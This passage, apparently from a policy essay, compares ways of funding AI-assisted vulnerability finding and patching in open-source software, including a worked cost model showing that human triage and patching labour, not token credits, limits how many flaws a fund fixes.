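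In March 2026, seven companies and company divisions, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, gave a further $12.5 million in grants, which Alpha-Omega manages with its sister project OpenSSF (Linux Foundation (2026)). Alpha-Omega wants to help at least 10,000 critical projects use advanced AI for security before attackers have the same capabilities. That is $1,250 per project, about a seventeenth of the price of an audit, so the plan can work only if most projects get tools and guidance rather than an engineer's time.

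Assuming a security engineer costs $200,000 a year, Anthropic's $4 million would pay for 20 engineers for a year. The roughly $15 million it would cost Anthropic to honour all the Glasswing credits would pay for another 75. Few of Glasswing's corporate members need that help, but many of the maintainers who received Anthropic's reports do.

Alignment researchers who study models' internals would often gain more from cloud computing than from credits, because they could run an open-weight model and keep a copy that no company can withdraw mid-project. However, their findings may not hold for a closed model such as Claude.

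A lab that pays half price under a lasting discount has a reason to spend tokens only on work it values, so the developer would waste less on people who apply because the offer is free. The lab could also plan a multi-year project around a known price, as American public agencies can with OpenAI's half-price deal, which runs to the end of 2028. A student with no budget would still need credits.

A legal right of access would help researchers whose findings a company would rather not see. The European Union's Digital Services Act already lets researchers approved by national regulators request data from the largest online platforms. Researchers who want to examine an AI model have no equivalent right. A regulator would have to decide who qualifies and how to protect the model's parameters, which could take years. The right also wouldn't pay for experiments, so it would work best alongside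 grants.

### A $10 million fund, worked through

Suppose a fund has $10 million to find and fix serious flaws in open-source software. A flaw counts as fixed when maintainers accept a patch. The costs below come from published figures where available.

- **Finding.** Anthropic's search of OpenBSD, at just under $20,000, found several dozen flaws, as Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, reported. Taking 40 as the number, each finding cost about $500 in tokens.
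- **Serious flaws.** At the 62.4% confirmation rate from Anthropic's May review, the fund needs 1.6 findings for each serious flaw.
- **Triage.** Assume two hours per finding at $150 an hour, or $300. Daniel Stenberg of curl has described hours or days per report, so this is at the low end.
- **Patching.** Assume $200 in tokens to draft each patch and four hours of a person's time ($600) to finish it and get it accepted.

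Each fixed flaw then needs about $1,000 in tokens (500 / 0.624 + 200) and $1,080 in people's time (300 / 0.624 + 600). The number of flaws fixed is whichever is smaller, the number the tokens can pay for or the number the people can handle:

fixed = min(token budget / 1,000, people budget / 1,080)

| | 95% to tokens | Half to people |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws the tokens could pay for | 9,500 | 5,000 |
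| Flaws the people could handle | about 460 | about 4,600 |
| Flaws fixed | about 460 | about 4,600 |

The fund that puts 95% into tokens has about $9 million left that nobody can turn into patches. Glasswing also put 96% into credits, but its corporate members supplied their own engineers and Anthropic paid outside firms to check open-source findings.

Even if triage were free, the balanced fund would fix about 5,000 flaws and the token-heavy fund about 830. The token-heavy fund would fix more only if all the human work on a fixed flaw cost less than $100, or 40 minutes at $150 an hour. If maintainers finished every patch without pay and the fund paid people only for triage, the token-heavy fund would fix more once triage cost less than about $62 per finding, or 25 minutes. A fund can get below $62 by leaving the labour to volunteers, but then the volunteers bear the cost.

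The answer can also change if finding flaws becomes very expensive. Above about $10,800 in tokens per fixed flaw, the balanced fund runs out of tokens first and fixes fewer flaws. Costs might be that high for software that experts have searched for years. OpenAI's $1.2 million search of Linux would exceed that threshold if it led to fewer than about 110 serious fixes.

Patch the Planet offers a rough check on the cost of people. Each selected project gets a Trail of Bits engineer for a week. By early November 2026, the program had covered 72 codebases and maintainers had accepted 472 patches, according to Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers*. That is about 6.6 patches per engineer-week, or $915 per patch at $150 an hour. If a week of a specialist firm's time costs as much as one of Alpha-Omega's audits, each patch costs about $3,200. At that price, the token-heavy fund would fix about 160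 flaws and the balanced fund about 1,600. Both prices are approximate because some of the patches fixed ordinary bugs and some projects may have received more than a week of work.

A week of expert help isn't always enough. Maintainers had accepted patches for 23% of the 2,055 issues the program had found, compared with 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source projects by November. But 67% of the issues still had no patch, and another 10% had a patch waiting for a maintainer's decision.

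Good preparation can reduce the human work needed to handle security reports. Trail of Bits privately reported several flaws in aiohttp, a Python networking library, and its maintainers wrote and merged all eight fixes within hours. The firm also found that a project's written guidance on its security assumptions greatly reduced false alarms. Paying a maintainer to spend a few days writing that guidance could save triage time on every later report, including those from other companies' models.

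A developer has a financial reason to choose the worse split. If a dollar of used credit costs the developer 15 cents, the token-heavy fund costs it at most $1.9 million and the balanced fund about $5.75 million, but it could announce either as $10 million. The token-heavy fund costs up to $4,200 per fixed flaw and the balanced one about $1,240. The developer could fix about 1,560 flaws by spending the same $1.9 million in better proportions, but it could no longer announce $10 million.

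These estimates hold only if the fund can find enough engineers. Its $5 million would pay for about 33,000 hours of work, or roughly 17 engineers for a year. Trail of Bits used a fifth of its workforce for the opening sprint of Patch the Planet, according to Digital Trends, so a fund ten times larger might have to train engineers as well as hire them.

### Proposals for larger programs

The largest source of philanthropic money is the OpenAI Foundation, which has pledged $1 billion in grants over a year. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba, the foundation's head of AI resilience, reported that it was finalizing more than $130 million in grants for his program, about 13% of the pledge, with more to come. The program covers biological threats, cyber defence, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people, but he gave no breakdown.

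Zaremba's cyber plans address a gap that credits leave. He expects to spend heavily on important organizations that have fewer resources than large companies and will find it harder to adopt AI defences quickly. He also wants independent institutions to evaluate the safety of models. The foundation expects to invest $25 billion in AI resilience and health research "in the years ahead".

Critics have focused on the size of the giving and its closeness to the company. Catherine Bracy, founder of the advocacy group TechEquity, called the foundation "a glorified corporate social responsibility program", and Don Howard of the James Irvine Foundation described its early grants as embarrassingly small for its resources, according to Granted AI. Beaty reported that OpenAI valued the foundation's stake in the company at $130 billion in October 2025, so $1 billion is less than 1% of it. The foundation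 would find it hard to sell a large part of that stake quickly, which is a partial defence of the amount.

The early grants show that the foundation can give money without tying it to a product. It awarded $40.5 million to 208 community organizations, an average of about $195,000, and let them spend it as they chose, so they could have spent it on a competitor's model or on no AI at all (OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*). An evaluator with such a grant would still have a conflict of interest in assessing OpenAI, since the foundation's wealth depends on the company's value.

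Governments have also paid for defensive AI. DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 with $29.5 million in prizes. In the final, the teams' systems found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted in open-source software and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. Real flaws are harder to judge than planted ones. DARPA had the finalists release their systems as open-source software, so defenders can keep using them without any company's approval.

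*The Great Refactor*, a 2025 proposal from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, goes further. Herbie Bradley and Girish Sastry suggested that the US government spend about $100 million on using AI to rewrite 100 million lines of important open-source code in Rust, a programming language that prevents many common memory errors. This would remove whole classes of flaws instead of fixing them one at a time. The main objection is that someone has to check that the new code behaves like the old and then maintain it for years. Maintainers who can't keep up with patches may not want to take on a new version of their entire project, so most of the $100 million might have to go to people here too.
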